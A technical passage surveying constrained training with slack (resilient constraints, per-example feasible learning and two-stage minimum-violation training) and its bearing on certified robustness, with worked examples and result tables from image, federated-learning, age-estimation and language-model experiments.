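Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, turn slack into a general rule. The designer states a nominal limit and a cost $h(u)$ for exceeding it by $u$. Training then relaxes the limit until the next small relaxation would cost as much as it gains:

$$h'(u)=-P'(b+u),$$

where $P$ is the best objective at each constraint level. The right-hand side is the multiplier at the relaxed level.

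In the quadratic example with $b=-0.1$ and β = 10, each unit of slack brings a gain of $2/\sqrt{u-0.1}-1$ and a penalty of $10u$. At $u=0.2$ the gain is 5.3 and the penalty is 2, so it is worth relaxing further. At $u=0.5$ the gain is 2.2 and the penalty is 5. The two are equal at $u=0.32$, as in the table. As $u$ falls towards 0.1, the smallest feasible relaxation, the gain grows without bound, so the rule always gives a feasible level.

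When several constraints have the same quadratic penalty on slack, those with larger multipliers get more slack. Hounie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the rule most relaxes the requirements that are hardest to meet. Their algorithm updates the network, the slacks and the multipliers in turn.

If $P$ is convex and $h$ meets mild conditions, a balance point exists, and it is unique if $h$ is strictly convex. The nominal limits don't have to be feasible, as long as the constraints hold with some margin at some finite relaxation. Such a relaxation is easy to find when the losses are bounded. Like the earlier theorems, this result doesn't directly cover the IBP loss.

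### Experiments with resilient constraints

In one experiment, Hounie and colleagues trained digit classifiers on randomly rotated, shifted or scaled versions of MNIST. They minimised the ordinary loss and set a limit of 0.1 on the average loss under the worst transformation of each type. They approximated the worst transformation by sampling. This is a form of robustness, but it doesn't involve certificates or norm-bounded attacks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

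| Data set | No constraints | Hard limits | Limits with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated (180°) | 94.49 | 94.55 | 95.38 |
| Rotated (90°) | 96.25 | 96.90 | 97.19 |
| Translated | 94.64 | 93.74 | 95.21 |
| Scaled | 97.47 | 97.92 | 98.20 |
| Original | 98.45 | 98.74 | 98.86 |

On the translated digits, hard limits did worse than no constraints, but constraints with slack did better than no constraints. The method gave the least slack to the transformations present in the data. Elsewhere the gains were small, and on the original digits the difference between hard limits and slack was barely larger than the reported uncertainty.

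The other experiment was about fairness between clients in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client's loss could exceed the average by only a small amount. Some clients held mostly examples of rare classes, which made their limits difficult to meet. The baseline, an earlier method, kept the limits hard but capped the multipliers. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. With slack, accuracy was higher at 77% to 94% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points. The largest drops in accuracy ranged from 9.1 to 23.3 points.

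Those losses would matter in certified training with a separate limit for each class, because the rule would give the most slack to the class that is hardest to certify. That class would have the weakest protection, and an attacker could concentrate on it.

### A constraint for every example

*Feasible Learning* drops the objective and requires only that the network's loss on every training example be at most a chosen level. Each example has its own multiplier, which serves as its weight in the training loss. The weight rises while the example's loss is above that level and can fall to zero once the loss is below it.

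On CIFAR-10, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues tried a limit of 0.51, which requires a probability of at least 0.6 for the correct class. Test accuracy was 92% with or without slack, compared with 93% for ordinary training. With a limit of zero, all three methods reached 93%.

For an infeasible case, they trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset, again with a limit of zero. No network can meet this limit, because the dataset contains duplicate photographs labelled with different ages. They standardised the ages before computing squared errors, and used a quadratic slack penalty with coefficient α in place of β.

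| Method | Mean error, training | Largest error, training | Mean error, test | Largest error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 11.11 |
| Hard limits | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 12.39 |
| Slack, α = 1 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 11.14 |
| Slack, α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 10.91 |
| Slack, α = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 11.33 |
| Slack, α = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 11.42 |
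| Slack, α = 0.0001 | 0.06 | 2.58 | 0.37 | 10.78 |

Hard limits gave the worst average and extreme test errors, which Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues attribute to multipliers that keep growing. Slack with α = 0.001 improved on ordinary training in every column except the last. But since there is no objective to trade against, α affects only the course of training, not which network is optimal. These differences therefore reflect stability and don't show how heavily to penalise a violation. In certified training with a clean loss as the objective, the penalty would also change the optimal network.

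Adding slack here minimises the sum of squared violations. A trainer could minimise that sum directly, without multipliers, but this simpler method reached only 87% to 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Large multipliers also help identify problem examples, which included blurred photographs, unusual ages and a repeated person with inconsistent labels. Multipliers on per-example verified losses might similarly show which images prevent a network from meeting its limit.

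### Recent uses

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies the resilient rule to limits on the forecast error at each future time step. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) apply slack to language models. They require every layer of a transformer to reduce the loss by a set fraction, and add quadratic slack because they cannot be sure that these constraints are strictly feasible.

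Their tests measure robustness to random noise and corrupted text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, with and without the constraints, and used another model to judge the answers. The two versions tied on clean inputs, and the constrained one won 69.93% of the time under strong noise. In video denoising, constraints improved results under stronger noise in five of nine cases and slightly worsened them in one. Random noise is a much easier test than a worst-case perturbation. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of slack, since the other models had no constraints.

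Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tune small language models under per-example constraints but do not test input robustness. In one task, the model must refuse each harmful prompt with at least a stated probability and rarely refuse safe ones. Quadratic slack keeps outliers from dominating, and the method reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. They also argue against letting a fixed share of examples violate the constraint, because those violations could be arbitrarily large. A requirement on certified accuracy has this weakness, since it counts an input that narrowly misses its certificate the same as one that the network confidently misclassifies.

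### Whether slack brings back a hand-set weight

Someone still has to choose $c$ or β, which looks much like choosing a fixed weight. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear penalty for relaxing the limit reproduces fixed-weight training whenever the constrained loss ends at or above that limit, as it must when the limit is unattainable. With a cap of 3, the quadratic example gives $\theta=0.5$ whether $b$ is −0.1 or −5. *Feasible Learning* reports good results over a wide range of α on the age task, but warns that other tasks and limits may need extensive tuning.

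A fixed weight and a capped multiplier give different results when the limit can be met. If the limit on $\theta^2$ is 1, a fixed weight of 3 still gives $\theta^2=0.25$, while a multiplier capped at 3 gives exactly 1. If the limit cannot be met, training ends with a violation that the designer can report. Suppose the verified loss had to be at most 0.277 to guarantee 60% certified accuracy, but training only reached 0.40. By the $\ln 2$ rule, the guarantee drops to 42% on the data used to measure the loss.

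A trainer using a fixed weight could compute the same gap by subtracting the limit from the final loss. Slack is useful because the designer has to state the limit before training, which keeps any relaxation visible, but it doesn't change the requirement itself.

A positive violation may also occur because the multiplier is too small, the limit is unattainable or the training is poor. Raising the multiplier helps to distinguish the first two causes. In the quadratic example with $b=0.25$, the violation disappears once the cap on the multiplier reaches 3, but with $b=-0.1$ it never falls below 0.1.

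### Finding the smallest attainable level first

Minimum-violation training avoids having to choose how heavily to penalise constraint violations by splitting training into two stages. The first minimises only the verified loss until it reaches $b$ or stops improving. If the loss reaches $b$, constrained training can start from that feasible network. If the loss stops improving above $b$, the second stage minimises the clean loss while limiting the verified loss to just above the level reached. Hounie and colleagues note that solvers for convex problems use a similar first phase to find a feasible starting point.

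The second stage needs a margin above the lowest constraint value found in the first. In the quadratic example, the first stage finds that $\theta^2$ can go no lower than 0. A limit of exactly 0 would bring back the problem with no finite multiplier and an objective of 4. Raising the limit to 0.05 gives a multiplier of 7.9 and an objective of 3.16. Even with this margin, the two-stage method gives robustness almost absolute priority, so its objective is higher than the 2.33 obtained with slack at β = 10.

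With one constraint per example, the first stage can minimise the largest loss, which gives the tightest limit that every example can meet. A single mislabelled image could then force a loose limit on all the others. Minimising the sum of the violations avoids this, but may leave a few examples far above the limit.

For a limit on the average verified loss, the first stage is ordinary IBP training at κ = 0. This finds only a loss that gradient descent can reach, and a better optimiser or architecture might reach a lower one. The lowest verified loss on the training data also need not give the highest certified accuracy on new images. In Kaulen and colleagues' search, the IBP networks with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 appear to have kept some weight on the clean loss until the end of training. A designer should therefore measure certified accuracy on held-out images before concluding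 from the first stage that a requirement cannot be met.
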